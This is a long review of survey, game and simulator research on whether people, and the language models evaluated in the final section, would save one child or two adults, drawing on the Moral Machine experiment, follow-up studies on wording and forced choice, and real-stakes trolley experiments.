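The strength of the preference for younger lives also depended on whether the question asked whom to save or whom to leave behind. When there are only two people, these questions should give matching answers, because saving one means leaving the other behind. Exchange rates might differ between the two questions as well, even if the respondents and the groups were the same.

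### One child against two adults

The closest thing to a direct test of the base case is a driving simulator study, *Human decisions in moral dilemmas are largely described by Utilitarianism* (Faulhaber, Dittmer and colleagues, 2017). It analysed the choices of 189 people who wore virtual reality headsets and drove towards figures in both lanes. The car moved at 36 km/h through fog, and drivers had about four seconds to pick a lane. All the figures were male.

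When one adult stood in one lane and two in the other, only seven of the 189 drivers hit the two. When there was one person in each lane, drivers tended to spare the younger one. To check that drivers weren't just avoiding smaller figures, the researchers also put a child in one lane and a kneeling adult of the same height in the other, and drivers still spared the child more often.

Another part of the experiment put children on the road and adults on the pavement. The pairs were one child against two adults, one child against one adult, and two children against one adult. Across the three pairs, most drivers spared the children. The results with one adult and with two adults differed significantly, so the number of adults mattered as well as age. Faulhaber and colleagues describe the majority only for the three pairs together, so it is unclear which side most drivers chose when one child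 faced two adults.

The situation also differed from a rescue. Drivers started on the road, so to spare the child they had to steer onto the pavement and hit two people who had reason to feel safe there. Anyone reluctant to do this had an extra reason to spare the adults. But some drivers thought the car was too slow to kill anyone, and the researchers suggest that drivers may have expected adults to survive a crash more often than children. That expectation would give even someone who valued all three lives equally a reason to spare the child. The drivers were also not typical of the public. Their average age was 24, and two-thirds were men.

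The Australian figures give another estimate of the result, although Peasgood and colleagues warn that weights for a few extra years of life do not apply to saving lives. For five more years of life, a 10-year-old counted as 1.14 adults of 40. If everyone who survives lives to 80, the child would gain 70 years and each adult 40. Applying the weight to all the child's years gives an exchange rate of 70 × 1.14 / 40, or almost exactly 2, which makes the base case a tie. But the child would spend most of those years as an adult, and if the extra weight ends at 25, the exchange rate falls to 1.8, which favors saving the two adults.

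A majority would probably save one schoolchild over two people of 55 or 60, but the choice between a schoolchild and two people of 40 could go either way. If both live to 80, a 10-year-old gains 2.8 times as many years as a 55-year-old. In most of the surveys, respondents also give young people some priority even when everyone gains the same number of years.

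## What did the Moral Machine experiment find about age and number?

Players of the Moral Machine strongly preferred to spare the young and to spare the larger group, but the game hardly ever made them choose between the two. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) describes this online game about a self-driving car whose brakes have failed. The game collected 39.6 million decisions from 233 countries and territories, while the surveys comparing children with adults had at most a few thousand respondents.

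### A car that cannot stop

The car can stay on course or swerve. Either way, it kills one group of characters and spares the other, and the player clicks on the outcome they prefer. Each group has one to five members drawn from 20 characters, including a boy, a girl, a man, a woman, an old man, an old woman, a baby in a stroller, doctors, athletes, a criminal, a dog and a cat. The choice is forced because the player has no option to treat both groups alike.

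A session consists of 13 scenarios. Twelve test six attributes of the characters, with two scenarios each for species, number, age, sex, fitness and social status. The thirteenth is a random mixture. In every scenario, the game also varies three other attributes, for a total of nine: which group the car is heading for, whether one group is inside the car, and whether pedestrians are crossing legally.

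About 2.3 million people played between June 2016 and December 2017, in ten languages. Awad and colleagues did not recruit them; they found the website themselves and chose to play. Most were men in their twenties or thirties who had been to college. When the researchers reweighted the American players to match the country's population by age, sex, income and education, the main results barely changed. Even after reweighting, though, players may judge differently from demographically similar people who would not choose to play.

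The results were also similar regardless of which side of the screen a group appeared on or when a scenario came in the session. Preferences were stronger among players who opened the written description of a scenario, so unclear pictures may have hidden part of the effect. The results don't show what people would do when driving. Azim Shariff, one of the researchers, told Scientific American's *Survey Polls the World* that nobody knows how preferences in an online game translate into behaviour.

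### Three-quarters of the decisions spared the young

Awad and colleagues measured each preference by its average marginal component effect (AMCE), the average change in a group's chance of being spared when one attribute changes. The strongest preference was for sparing humans over pets, followed by sparing more lives and then sparing the young. A young group's chance of being spared was 0.49 higher than an old group's. Every age scenario set a younger group against an older one, so the two chances add up to 1. Players therefore spared the younger group about 74.5% of the time and the older group about 25.5%.

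Older players shared this preference. Awad and colleagues split the players who answered a survey about themselves by age, sex, education, income, politics and religion, and both halves of every split favoured the young.

The effect of number was larger when the larger side had more extra characters, from one to four. The headline figure is an average, about equal to the effect of two extra characters, so the effect of one extra character, the difference in the base case, was smaller than that figure.

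Players cared much less about whether the car had to swerve. They let it stay on course only about 53% of the time, an effect of 0.06, so the distinction between doing and allowing harm seems to have had little influence on the average decision.

The results on age conflict with official advice in Germany. In 2017, an ethics commission on automated driving opposed any distinction based on personal features such as age, but left open whether a car may sacrifice a few people to save more. Under those rules, a car might be allowed to spare two adults instead of one child because that saves more people, but it could never favor the child because of age.

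### Why these effects do not rank age against number

The AMCE is 0.49 for age and slightly larger for number, but the two estimates come from separate sets of scenarios, which Awad and colleagues describe in the supplement to their paper. Their similar size doesn't by itself show that age and number carry almost equal weight.

| Scenarios | Share of a session | Group sizes | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
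| Age | 2 of 13 | Equal | A girl or a woman |
| Number | 2 of 13 | Unequal | A girl, or another girl and a man |
| Random | 1 of 13 | Any | A girl or two men |

In the age scenarios, the game drew pairs of characters of the same sex and put the younger member of each pair on one side and the older on the other. Each pair was a child and an adult, an adult and an old person, or a child and an old person, so a "young" character could be a grown man facing an old one. Only a third of the possible pairs match the base case of a child and an adult, and the figure of 0.49 averages over all three kinds.

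In the number scenarios, the game put identical characters on both sides and then added one or more to one side. If one side has a girl and the other has a girl and a man, either choice saves a child. Omar, who counts a child as 1.5 adults, compares 1.5 with 2.5, and someone who counts a child as 100 adults compares 100 with 101. Both save the larger group, so the scenario shows whether the extra man counts for anything, but not how many men would outweigh a girl. The extra characters could also be pets, so the larger group did not always include more people.

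The size of the age effect also depends on a design decision. In the scenarios used to estimate it, young groups always faced older ones. Awad and colleagues left scenarios with similar groups on both sides out of the main results to keep the comparison between attributes fair. They expected that including an equal number of these scenarios would halve the effects of age and four other attributes but leave the effect of number unchanged. The AMCE for age would then be about 0.25, even with the same preferences.

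Another published figure comes closer to the base case. In the random scenarios, a girl alone on her side had a survival chance 0.15 higher than a lone man or woman. This advantage is much smaller than 0.49, partly because the girl faced one to five characters of any kind instead of an older person. A lone character was usually outnumbered, sometimes by other children and sometimes by pets, so who that character was often made no difference. Comparing youth with number on this scale would require knowing how much a lone adult's chance rises when a second adult joins them.

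Only the random scenarios could set a child against a larger group of adults, and they rarely set one child against two adults. If every group size and every character was equally likely, one boy or girl would face exactly two ordinary adults in about one random scenario in 12,500, or roughly 240 of the 39.6 million total decisions. Including every other non-elderly adult, such as doctors, athletes and criminals, would raise the count to about 10,000. The data are public, so a researcher could count these decisions directly, although occupation and criminality would influence many of them.

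The game also provides almost no evidence of how any individual player ranks age against number, because a session has only one random scenario. A typical player who finished one session faced a conflict between the two at most once.

### A score for every character

With so few direct comparisons, the alternative is to estimate how much each character counts and then calculate the answer. Agrawal and colleagues estimated these values with their model that adds up a score for each character. They used only the decisions in which both groups were pedestrians.

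The model predicted 75.6% of decisions correctly, and a neural network predicted 76.8%. People disagreed about the same scenarios, so even predicting the majority's choice every time was correct for only 80.4% of decisions.

The difference of about one percentage point conceals large errors in particular scenarios. One example, with one man and one boy, comes from *Using Machine Learning to Guide Cognitive Modeling* (Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths, 2019), an earlier version of this work based on 12.5 million decisions. When the car was heading for the man, only 11% of players saved him. The additive model predicted 42%, and the neural network predicted 10%.

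One likely reason for the error is that a boy has the same score in every scenario. Players overwhelmingly save the boy when the groups differ only in age, but his presence matters less when they differ in several ways. A single score for both situations falls somewhere in between, so it is too low when only age differs.

Adding six terms for differences between the groups, such as old against young or more against fewer, raised the earlier model's accuracy from 76.3% to 77.1%, close to the neural network's 77.4%. In the later version, the same terms raised accuracy from 75.6% to 76.0%, which closed only about a third of the gap with the neural network. Agrawal and colleagues closed the rest by adding finer distinctions, including separate terms for children against adults and for adults against old people.

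Agrawal and colleagues also found that an adult companion could change how players treated a child. If scores simply add up, adding a woman to both sides of a choice between a girl and an old woman should make no difference. It made little difference when the girl's side was crossing legally or there was no signal. But when the car was heading for a girl who was crossing illegally, 66% of players saved her if she was alone, and only 53% saved the pair if a woman was with her. The researchers suggest that players excused a child for breaking the rules but held an adult responsible. The base case avoids this complication only if the person or AI answering accepts that nobody is to blame.

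The accuracy figures don't measure how much number matters. In the earlier version, a model that gave every character the same score, including pets, was right 57.1% of the time, barely better than guessing. But ten of the 13 scenarios in a session had equal numbers on both sides, and a model that only counts characters could do no better than guess in those.

These scores describe all players together. *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (2017) instead estimated separate preferences for each of 1.3 million players, using 18.3 million decisions, an average of 14 per player. It described each player's preferences with 23 numbers, including a weight for the total number of characters. In a model that adds up scores, such a weight cannot distinguish a concern for number from the value placed on each character, because increasing the weight has the same effect as raising every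 character's score by the same amount.

Fourteen answers are not enough to determine 23 numbers without further assumptions. *A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making* (2018) simplifies the problem by scoring abstract moral dimensions instead of every character. It also assumes that individuals resemble the groups they belong to, which lets it combine a person's few answers with what is known about the group. This improves the estimate for each player but makes it rely heavily on other people's answers.

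### One child against two adults, by calculation

Agrawal and colleagues published several sets of scores. The simplest to apply comes from a model that combines individual scores with extra terms for certain combinations of characters, none of which affects one child facing two ordinary adults when there is no crossing signal. The scores are 0.692 for a man, 0.865 for a woman, 1.130 for a boy and 1.291 for a girl. Leaving aside the car's path, they give the child these chances of being spared:

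| | Two men | A man and a woman | Two women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boy | 44% | 39% | 35% |
| Girl | 48% | 43% | 39% |

Two adults outscore one child in every combination. If boys and girls are equally likely, as are men and women, the child's average score is 1.21 and an adult's is 0.78. One child counts as about 1.56 adults, very close to Omar's rate, and has a 41% chance of being saved over two adults. The penalty for swerving is 0.274, which lowers the child's chance to 35% if the car must swerve to save the child and raises it to 48% if the car must swerve to save the adults.

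This prediction assumes that two adults count twice as much as one, and that a child's score is the same against one adult or two. The comparison between the man and the boy casts doubt on the second assumption. If the average adult score and the swerving penalty stay the same, the boy would need a score of about 2.6 for the formula to match the 89% of players who saved him. A child with that score would count as more than three adults and would have a 73% chance of being saved over two adults.

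In the final model of Agrawal and colleagues, the individual scores alone give the child a 44% chance of being saved. The model also has terms for differences between groups, which add 0.800 to the larger group's score and subtract 0.150 from the score of adults who face children. If both terms apply, and one again ignores the car's path and crossing signals, the child's chance falls to 29%. But the data used to estimate these terms came mostly from scenarios in which only number or only age varied, so it is uncertain whether the terms can simply be added when both vary.

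The fitted models therefore point towards saving the two adults, but the result is too weak to replace a count of the random scenarios. The models also don't specify the adults' ages, which matter to anyone who counts years of life, because the game calls its middle group only "man" and "woman".

### Differences between countries

Awad and colleagues sorted the 130 countries with at least 100 players into three clusters by their players' preferences. The Western cluster contains North America and much of Europe. The Eastern cluster includes Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia, and the Southern cluster consists mainly of Latin America and places with French influence. The preference for sparing the young was much weaker in the Eastern cluster than in the other two, and strongest in the Southern cluster. Similar clusters appeared among players who saw only the pictures, so translated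 wording does not explain the clusters.

Players in every ranked country preferred on balance to spare the larger group, and also the younger one. Ng and Kasneci (2026) explain in *Auditing LLM-Governed Social Robots with Culture-Specific Moral Gradients* that the project's country rankings can easily mislead. The project's website rescales each preference across 117 countries, so that the weakest becomes 0 and the strongest becomes 1. On the preference for more lives, Japan scores 0.00 and the United States 0.68. Japan's score means that its players had the weakest preference for saving more lives, not that they were indifferent to number.

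Awad and colleagues also compared the results with a measure of individualism, which rates how much a culture emphasises the individual over the group. Across 87 countries, players from more individualistic cultures more strongly preferred to spare more lives (a correlation of 0.5), which the researchers connect to the value these cultures place on each individual. These players also more strongly preferred to spare the young (a correlation of 0.43), which the researchers attribute to greater respect for older people in collectivist cultures.

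Both preferences are stronger in individualistic countries, so a country's individualism can't be used to predict whether its players would save the child or the two adults. In the supplement by Awad and colleagues, the preference for the young and the preference for the larger group have a correlation of 0.65 across all 130 countries. If players in some countries answered more carelessly, both preferences would appear weaker there, which could produce part of this correlation. Carelessness can't be the whole explanation, because it would also weaken the preference for sparing people who cross legally, and that preference was slightly weaker in countries that favoured the young and the larger group more strongly.

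## What changes when people may refuse to rank, are asked again, or must act?

The Moral Machine does not let players answer that a self-driving car should ignore age. In *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, Bigman and Gray (2020) randomly divided 2,352 Americans and Britons into two groups. People in the first group had to say whether a car should kill elderly people to save children or kill children to save elderly people. People in the second could also answer that the car should treat the lives of both equally.

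The forced answers closely matched those from the Moral Machine, but most people chose equal treatment when it was offered as a third option. About 77% wanted the car to treat children and elderly people equally. The change was even greater for gender. 87.7% saved the women over the men when they had to choose, but 97.9% asked for equal treatment when they could. Of the eight features Bigman and Gray asked about, the number of people was the only one for which equal treatment was not the most common answer. Most people still wanted the car to save more lives.

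Bigman and Gray compare these forced choices to asking people whether a car should kill black people or white people. The answers might reveal a racial bias, but they wouldn't show that anyone wants cars to choose by race. This comparison works better for sex or social status than for age. Few people would defend a preference for the rich after thinking about it, but many philosophers and health economists defend some priority for the young.

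In another of their experiments, 993 people chose which of two self-driving cars to allow on the road. One car's decisions depended only on features of the situation, such as how many people it would kill and whether it had to swerve. The other's also depended on personal features such as age, sex and status. Almost 90% chose the first car, which would save the two adults in the base case if swerving played no part. But people had to accept or reject the personal features all together, so someone who wanted the car to protect children but not to favour the rich had no suitable option.

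### The missing word "kill"

Awad, Dsouza and colleagues defended the Moral Machine in *Reply to: Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles* (2020). They pointed out that the first two options used the word "kill" but the third did not, which made equal treatment sound better than it was. The third option could just as accurately have said that the car "should indiscriminately kill children and elderly people".

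Bigman and Gray had already tried a more neutral wording with 843 Americans. They changed the third option to say that the car should decide whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. Support for equal treatment fell by 16 to 27 percentage points on half of the questions. For age, it fell from 77% to 61%. The wording therefore explains part of the original result, but a majority still wanted the car to ignore age.

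Awad and colleagues also had unpublished data from the Moral Machine itself. After their 13 decisions, players could set a slider for each of the nine attributes. The age slider had a baby at one end and an elderly person at the other, so a player could value both equally by leaving it in the middle. Among the 585,531 players who moved at least one slider, the settings clearly favoured the young and the larger group. For sex and fitness, the most common setting was the middle.

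Social status was the one clear exception. Players had tended to save high-status characters in the scenarios, but on the slider they mostly chose equality. This suggests that players used the sliders to reject a preference their choices had implied, and that most did not want to reject their preference for the young.

The sliders were also biased, though, because each one started at a rough estimate of the player's preference, calculated from the choices they had just made. Players who had favoured the young therefore had to move the slider to say that age should not count. Awad and colleagues found the same pattern among players who moved it, but those players may still have left it close to where it started. Bigman and Gray's main samples were also much more like the general public than people who seek out an online game about car crashes.

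Neither method set age against number, so we have to combine the answers about each. Someone who wants the car to ignore age and save more lives would save the two adults, as Nora does. Someone who sets one slider towards the young and another towards the larger group could save either side.

### Ignoring age still leaves a choice

"Treat them equally" is also an incomplete instruction, because the car must still hit someone. *Impartiality Preferences in Sacrificial Moral Dilemmas Involving Autonomous Vehicles* (Paulo, Kirchmair and Bigman, 2025) therefore distinguishes impartiality from the rule the car uses to decide. Following the philosopher Bernard Gert, it defines a choice as impartial if a certain kind of consideration, such as age, has no influence on it. A car that ignores age still needs a decision rule, such as choosing at random, alternating between the two kinds of victim, staying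 on course or saving as many people as possible.

These rules can lead to very different results. Paulo and colleagues imagine a car that is about to hit a child and its mother. It can swerve left and kill only the child, or swerve right and kill only the mother. If it follows a rule of inaction, both die. If it follows a rule of saving the most lives, it must swerve, but it can go either way. If it chooses at random among going straight, left or right, there is a one-in-three chance that both die. A sensible rule might combine the last two, so that the car always swerves but picks the direction at random.

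In the base case, a rescuer who ignores age could save the two adults because there are more of them. She could also toss a coin, as Taurek would, or save the child this time and the adults next time. If she does nothing, all three will die.

Paulo and colleagues tested three of the rules on 102 people. Each person answered nine questions, one for each combination of three pairs of victims (a child and an elderly person, a doctor and a homeless person, a man and a woman) and three versions of the third option. In one version, the car would alternate between killing the doctor and killing the homeless person, so all the options mentioned killing.

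| | Chose the impartial option |
|---|---|
| Man or woman | 90% |
| Doctor or homeless person | 74% |
| Child or elderly person | 41% |
| When the rule was inaction | 76% |
| When the rule was random choice | 67% |
| When the rule was alternation | 61% |

The other 59% of answers on age all favoured the child. Support for ignoring age was 77% when the option was described as equal treatment, 61% when the wording mentioned killing and 41% when it explained how the car would decide. Part of this decline may come from differences between the samples, and 102 people is a small sample. But some people who like the idea of equal treatment probably change their minds when they see that it means running over the child half the time.

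Paulo and colleagues use the same distinction to reinterpret a 2021 finding by the psychologists Julian De Freitas and Mina Cikara. People were more outraged by cars that deliberately killed members of one group, such as the old or the young, than by cars that chose at random, even when the victims did not belong to the group they favoured. De Freitas and Cikara concluded that people prefer random choice. Paulo and colleagues think people accept random choice only because it is impartial. Their own study supports this, because inaction was more popular.

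Rule 9 of Germany's 2017 ethics code for automated driving bans distinguishing between people by age and also requires impartiality. Bigman and Gray cite it in support of their view, but it does not settle whether a car that must hit either a child or an adult should hit the child or the adult.

### Priorities that a single choice cannot show

Someone who wants to alternate between saving the child and saving the adults cannot express this in a single choice. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (Flanigan and Si, 2026) studies priorities like this, which apply to a policy as a whole. One example is proportionality, the idea that no group should bear more than its fair share of the harm. Under proportionality, the right choice in one emergency depends on what happens in the others.

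Suppose Clara advises a rescue service that will face the base case twice. Above all, she wants the service to alternate, saving the child once and the adults once. She also slightly prefers saving children. Her score for a policy is 0.9 times its score for alternating plus 0.1 times the share of emergencies in which the child survives.

| First emergency | Second emergency | Taking turns | Saving children | Clara's score |
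|---|---|---|---|---|
| Child | Child | 0 | 1 | 0.10 |
| Child | Adults | 1 | 0.5 | 0.95 |
| Adults | Child | 1 | 0.5 | 0.95 |
| Adults | Adults | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Now a researcher asks Clara only about the first emergency. She wants the service to save whichever side it won't save in the second, but the question doesn't tell her which that will be. If she gives both possibilities equal weight, her reasons for taking turns cancel out, and her slight preference for children leads her to name the child. She gives the same answer about the second emergency. A policy built from her answers will therefore save the child both times. Clara gives that policy a score of only 0.10, though a policy she scores at 0.95 was available.

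Asking Clara more questions of this kind would not help. Flanigan and Si prove that when a priority cancels out in this way, no method that uses only single comparisons can recover how much it matters to the person. The proof assumes that people treat all possible policies for the other cases alike, which may not be true. If Clara assumes that rescue services usually save the larger group, she might name the child to restore the balance, and the researcher would mistake this for a strong preference for youth. The researcher could avoid both mistakes by asking how often the service should save the child. Flanigan and Si suggest asking people directly about their priorities and using the answers to interpret their choices.

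### Torn or indifferent

A forced choice can also hide that someone cannot decide. Flanigan and Si distinguish two reasons for such indecision. A person is indifferent when nothing they care about favours either option, as when a trolley will hit either a plastic bag or an old sandwich. They are in conflict when strong reasons favour both, as when it will hit either their mother or 1,000 strangers.

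The model of Flanigan and Si distinguishes conflict from indifference by adding up the reasons on each side separately. Suppose that in the base case, a man's concern for the young counts 0.45 in favour of the child, and his concern for saving more people counts 0.50 in favour of the adults. The total is 0.95 and the difference is only 0.05, so he is in conflict. Nora, choosing between one child and one adult, has no reason on either side, so her total and difference are both 0. A standard random utility model uses only the difference, so it would describe the two people as almost the same.

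Interviews suggest that people often feel conflicted about these choices. Flanigan and Si studied transcripts of 20 people thinking aloud about who should get a kidney. They found signs of indecision in 18 of the transcripts, such as going back and forth or saying the choice was hard. One person said "I wouldn't sleep well after making this decision" about choosing between a patient who had a dependent and would gain 10 years and a patient who had no dependents and would gain 20.

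Flanigan and Si then used simulated people to test how much forcing an answer matters. A program tried to learn how much weight each simulated person gave to five features of the candidates for a scarce resource. When the simulated people were undecided but had to answer, they tossed a coin, followed their most important consideration or picked the candidate most like themselves.

The program's estimates of the weights were then wrong by 14 to 24% of the largest possible error. When the simulated people followed their most important consideration, the program overestimated that consideration's weight in 38 of 40 runs. Similarly, if a woman cares somewhat more about how many people are saved than about their ages, and decides by number whenever she is torn, her choices will make the gap look much larger than it is. On average, decisions based on these estimates were nearly as good as the best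 available, but the worst single decision lost 17 to 39% of the value at stake.

The program's error was much smaller when people could answer "undecided" and the program used those answers. In one typical setting, where the largest possible error was 2, the error fell below 0.05 after about 25 questions and reached 0.014 after 100. After 100 questions, the error was 0.16 when people had to choose and their answers fitted the program's assumptions perfectly, and 0.34 when people could say they were undecided but the program threw those answers away. Letting people say whether they were indifferent or in conflict made almost no further difference.

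In the base case, "undecided" is so informative because it suggests that *c*, the weight of a child's life relative to an adult's, is close to 2, while "adults" shows only that *c* is at most 2. The simulated people reported their indecision accurately, apart from some random error, but real people may also choose "undecided" to avoid thinking about an unpleasant question. When the simulated people were undecided about most questions, the program learned more from forced answers.

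### The same question on another day

People's answers also vary from one day to the next. In the second experiment of the kidney study by Boerstler and colleagues, only five of the 52 people in the main analysis answered all six repeated questions the same way every time. Boerstler and colleagues also cite an earlier study in which 8 to 20% of people changed their verdict on whether to sacrifice some people to save others.

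Slips of the mouse explain very little of this inconsistency. After each choice in the second experiment, a window asked people to confirm which patient would get the kidney, and they went back less than 2% of the time. Haste doesn't explain it either, since on the most divisive question people took longer on average when they departed from their usual answer (13.7 seconds) than when they gave it (9.1 seconds). As in the study by Keswani and colleagues, people changed their answers more often when the choice was close.

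People seem to change their answers more because the choice is difficult than because they are careless. Someone whose switching point is close to two adults may therefore save the child on Monday and the two adults on Thursday, yet save ten adults over the child every time. Her switching point is better described as a range than an exact number.

Boerstler and colleagues also fitted a separate statistical model to each person's answers in each session. Two models of the same person agreed on about 80% of all possible pairs of patients. When the researchers ran the same test on artificial answers that followed one fixed rule, the models agreed only 89% of the time. More than half of the disagreement between a person's models therefore seems to come from fitting each model to just 60 answers, rather than from the person changing how they decide.

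A change of wording can make people use a different principle. In *How Do People Value Life?*, Li and colleagues (2010) asked people to rate vaccine distribution policies for a flu epidemic. When the policies were described in terms of lives saved, people judged them by how many years of life the beneficiaries would gain. When they were described in terms of lives lost, people also considered how many years the beneficiaries had already lived, and gave priority to the young.

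These two principles can give opposite answers in the base case. Someone counting years gained would save two adults of 40 over a child of 8, but someone who considers how little life the child has had may save the child. People might therefore choose to save the adults more often when asked "whom would you save?" than when asked "whom would you let die?" Li and colleagues asked about vaccine policies rather than rescues, so this remains a prediction.

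### What people do when someone will get hurt

Nobody can test the base case with real deaths, but researchers have tested milder dilemmas. Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets (2018), in *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys*, showed students two cages wired to an electroshock machine. The students were told that after 20 seconds, five mice in one cage would receive a very painful shock unless they pressed a button to send it to a single mouse in the other. The machine did not shock any mice, but most students found the decision very uncomfortable.

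Of the 192 students who faced this choice, 16% let the five mice be shocked. Among 83 others who only read about it, 34% said they would do so. All the students had also judged ten hypothetical dilemmas about sacrificing some people to save others. Those judgments predicted what students said they would do, but did not significantly predict what students did when the mice were in front of them. They did predict how quickly students pressed the button and how much they doubted their decision.

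Evans and Brandt (2019) pointed out that one result in this comparison being statistically significant and the other not does not show that the two differ significantly. When they tested the difference directly, it was not significant. Bostyn and Roets (2019), in *Should Trolleys Be Scared of Mice?*, accepted the point but replied that the experiment had too few participants to test the difference. They still thought hypothetical judgments were probably a worse guide to real behaviour than to hypothetical behaviour.

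Colman, Gold and Pulford (2019) thought hypothetical judgments probably predict behaviour to some extent. Białek, Turpin and Fugelsang (2019) argued that such judgments are worth studying even if they do not predict behaviour. Few people will face a trolley problem, but many will judge someone who has made a similar decision. Similarly, a survey about how self-driving cars should behave measures what people would accept from a machine, not how they would act themselves in 20 seconds.

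Later experiments have found some connection between hypothetical and real choices. For *Consequential Ethical Dilemmas*, Dickinson (2026) invited back 301 people who had answered trolley problems four or five years earlier. This time, the trolley threatened other participants' one-dollar bonuses, and people's old answers significantly predicted whose money they saved. The long gap makes the result more impressive, but losing a dollar is a very minor harm.

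*Beyond Hypothetical Trolleys*, a later study by Bostyn's group, set one person against two, as in the base case, but with real pain. Each of 794 participants could let two volunteers receive an electric shock or redirect it to a third. Participants' earlier answers to hypothetical dilemmas predicted their choices moderately well, although Bostyn calls the connection "only very modest" in *What a real-life 'trolley problem' reveals about morality*.

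The sex of the volunteers made no significant difference to what people did. By contrast, 87.7% of Bigman and Gray's respondents saved women when they had to choose. A brief shock is far less serious than death, and none of these experiments varied the victims' ages. But the result is a reason to doubt that people would favor the young as strongly in a real forced choice as in a hypothetical one.

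Everyone in the shock experiment faced the same decision again after watching the volunteers receive the first shock. About a third switched, mostly to spread the pain more fairly. Like Clara, they cared about the two decisions together, which neither choice alone would have revealed. Others gave reasons unrelated to fairness or total pain. One thought the single volunteer was already unlucky to be sitting alone, while the other two had each other. Someone could likewise save the child in the base case because the child is alone, without giving any weight to the child's age.

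## Whom do language models choose to save?

Most language models released between 2023 and 2025 save the larger group when the groups differ only in size, and many do so more reliably than people. The models agree much less about age. When the larger group is also older, they usually still save it, especially if they reason before answering.

### Putting the question to a model

Researchers describe the crash in words and ask for a short answer. *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* (bin Ahmad and Takemoto, 2024) required each model to reply "Case 1" or "Case 2". *Language Model Alignment in Multilingual Trolley Problems* (Jin, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2025) gave each model an unfinished answer to complete. In one prompt, a self-driving car's brakes had failed and either a boy or an elderly man would die, and the answer broke off after "it should save". Jin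 and colleagues asked every question in both orders, in this case once with the boy first and once with the man first.

Because a model's answer can vary between runs, researchers either repeat the question and count the answers or look up the probability the model gives each answer. Jin and colleagues instead set the temperature to zero, which makes a model always produce its most probable next word. A model that gives saving the boy a probability of only 51% will then save him every time, so a slight preference looks the same as an overwhelming one.

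Models also sometimes refuse to choose. GPT-3 declined 12.1% of Jin and colleagues' questions, and newer models declined far more. They answered readily when the choice was between people and pets or between more and fewer lives, but avoided choosing between men and women. Jin and colleagues altered four models to suppress refusals, which brought their answers closer to people's, though some refusals remained. In *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?*, Samway, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2025) asked a question up to ten times if a model refused or ignored the required format. A model that declines nine times and then names the child therefore counts as having chosen the child. Most of Bigman and Gray's respondents wanted cars to ignore age when the survey offered that option, and refusing may be the closest a model can come to giving that answer in a forced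 choice.

### Number and age, tested separately

In 2024, bin Ahmad and Takemoto gave between 5,000 and 50,000 Moral Machine scenarios to each of 52 models. They measured each preference by its average marginal component effect (AMCE). If every scenario that tests group size sets a larger group against a smaller one, an effect of 0.7 means the model spares the larger group 85% of the time.

| | Effect of number | Larger group spared |
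|---|---|---|
| People | 0.6 or 0.7 | 80 to 85% |
| o1-mini | about 1.0 | nearly always |
| GPT-4 | above 0.9 | over 95% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | above 0.8 | over 90% |
| GPT-4o | 0.7 | 85% |
| Gemini 1.0 and 1.5 | 0.4 to 0.8 | 70 to 90% |
| PaLM 2 | −0.3 | 35% |
| Gemma 2, two smaller versions | −0.4 | 30% |

The paper gives the human effect as 0.6 in some places and 0.7 in others, so small differences between models and people mean little. The negative effects are more surprising, because they show that PaLM 2 and the smaller Gemma 2 models spared the smaller group more often than the larger one. No principle in this debate supports that preference.

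Age had less influence on several of these models than on people. The effect of age was about 0.5 for people but only 0.2 for most versions of GPT-4o, which spared the younger group 60% of the time. For the later versions of GPT-3.5 it was close to zero. GPT-4o's answers depended much more on the number of people in a group than on their ages. It would therefore probably save two adults over one child, but these results don't prove it, because these scenarios, like the original ones, mostly varied number and age separately. A number effect close to 1, like o1-mini's, would fit both Nora and Ruth, so only the age effect would distinguish them.

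Researchers often combine all nine effects into one distance from human answers, which can hide such differences. GPT-3.5 was the second-closest family to people overall, even though age barely affected the choices of its later versions. *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (Takemoto, 2026) measured this distance in 75 model configurations, most of them released in 2024 and 2025. On average, a model ten times larger was about 21% closer to people. Models that reason at length before answering were closer than others of the same size, particularly among small models. The paper analyses only the total distance and reports the separate effects of age and number in an online table. The total cannot show whether larger models favour the young more, because a model that barely favours them (an age effect of 0.2) and one that nearly always does (0.8) are equally far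 from the human 0.5.

Jin and colleagues asked 19 models, including GPT-3, GPT-4, GPT-4o mini and several versions of Llama, Gemma and Qwen, 98,440 questions in 107 languages. Llama 3.1 70B came closest to human answers and GPT-4o mini was furthest away. A model's overall distance from human answers correlated at 0.69 with its answers on age, but only at 0.30 with its answers on number. The three models furthest from people tended to favour the young more strongly than people do, while GPT-4o in the other study favoured them less strongly. The two studies used different models, languages and prompts, so there is no single answer to whether models favour the young more or less than people do.

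The language of the question can also affect whom a model saves. In one example, the answers in German and Swahili favored saving a boy because he had more life ahead of him, while the answer in Chinese favored saving an elderly man for his experience and contribution to society. Most models' answers were at least as close to human answers in languages with few speakers as in widely spoken ones.

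Jin and colleagues never asked whether to save one child or two adults. When they varied the number of people, they put the same kind of character on both sides, and when they compared people of different ages, they kept the groups equal in size.

Ng and Kasneci replaced the crash with a robot that must decide whom to help first. They tested GPT-4o, DeepSeek R1, Mistral Large and Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite in English, Chinese, Japanese and Spanish. When the choice was between many people and few, nearly half of the results were identical in all four languages. Identical results were most common in a hotel evacuation, where people risked lung damage, and least common in dementia therapy.

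The effect of age was less consistent. In Chinese, the models strongly favoured the younger person in 14 of 16 sets of answers about care, where a child and a grandparent both needed comfort. But they leaned towards the older person in 13 of 16 sets about public services, where an unemployed young adult competed for welfare support with an older adult who had chronic needs. The models may have been responding to need as much as to age.

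### A larger group of older people

Samway and colleagues set age against number. Their 640 dilemmas vary both the ages and the sizes of the groups, and include one girl against five elderly women. They also include boys against men and one person against two, so they probably include one child against two adults.

The study scores each model by the share of possible extra lives it saves when the groups differ in size. A model that always saves the larger group scores 1, and one that always saves the smaller group scores 0. In the dilemmas about age, models averaged 0.78 when they reasoned before choosing and 0.61 when they chose first.

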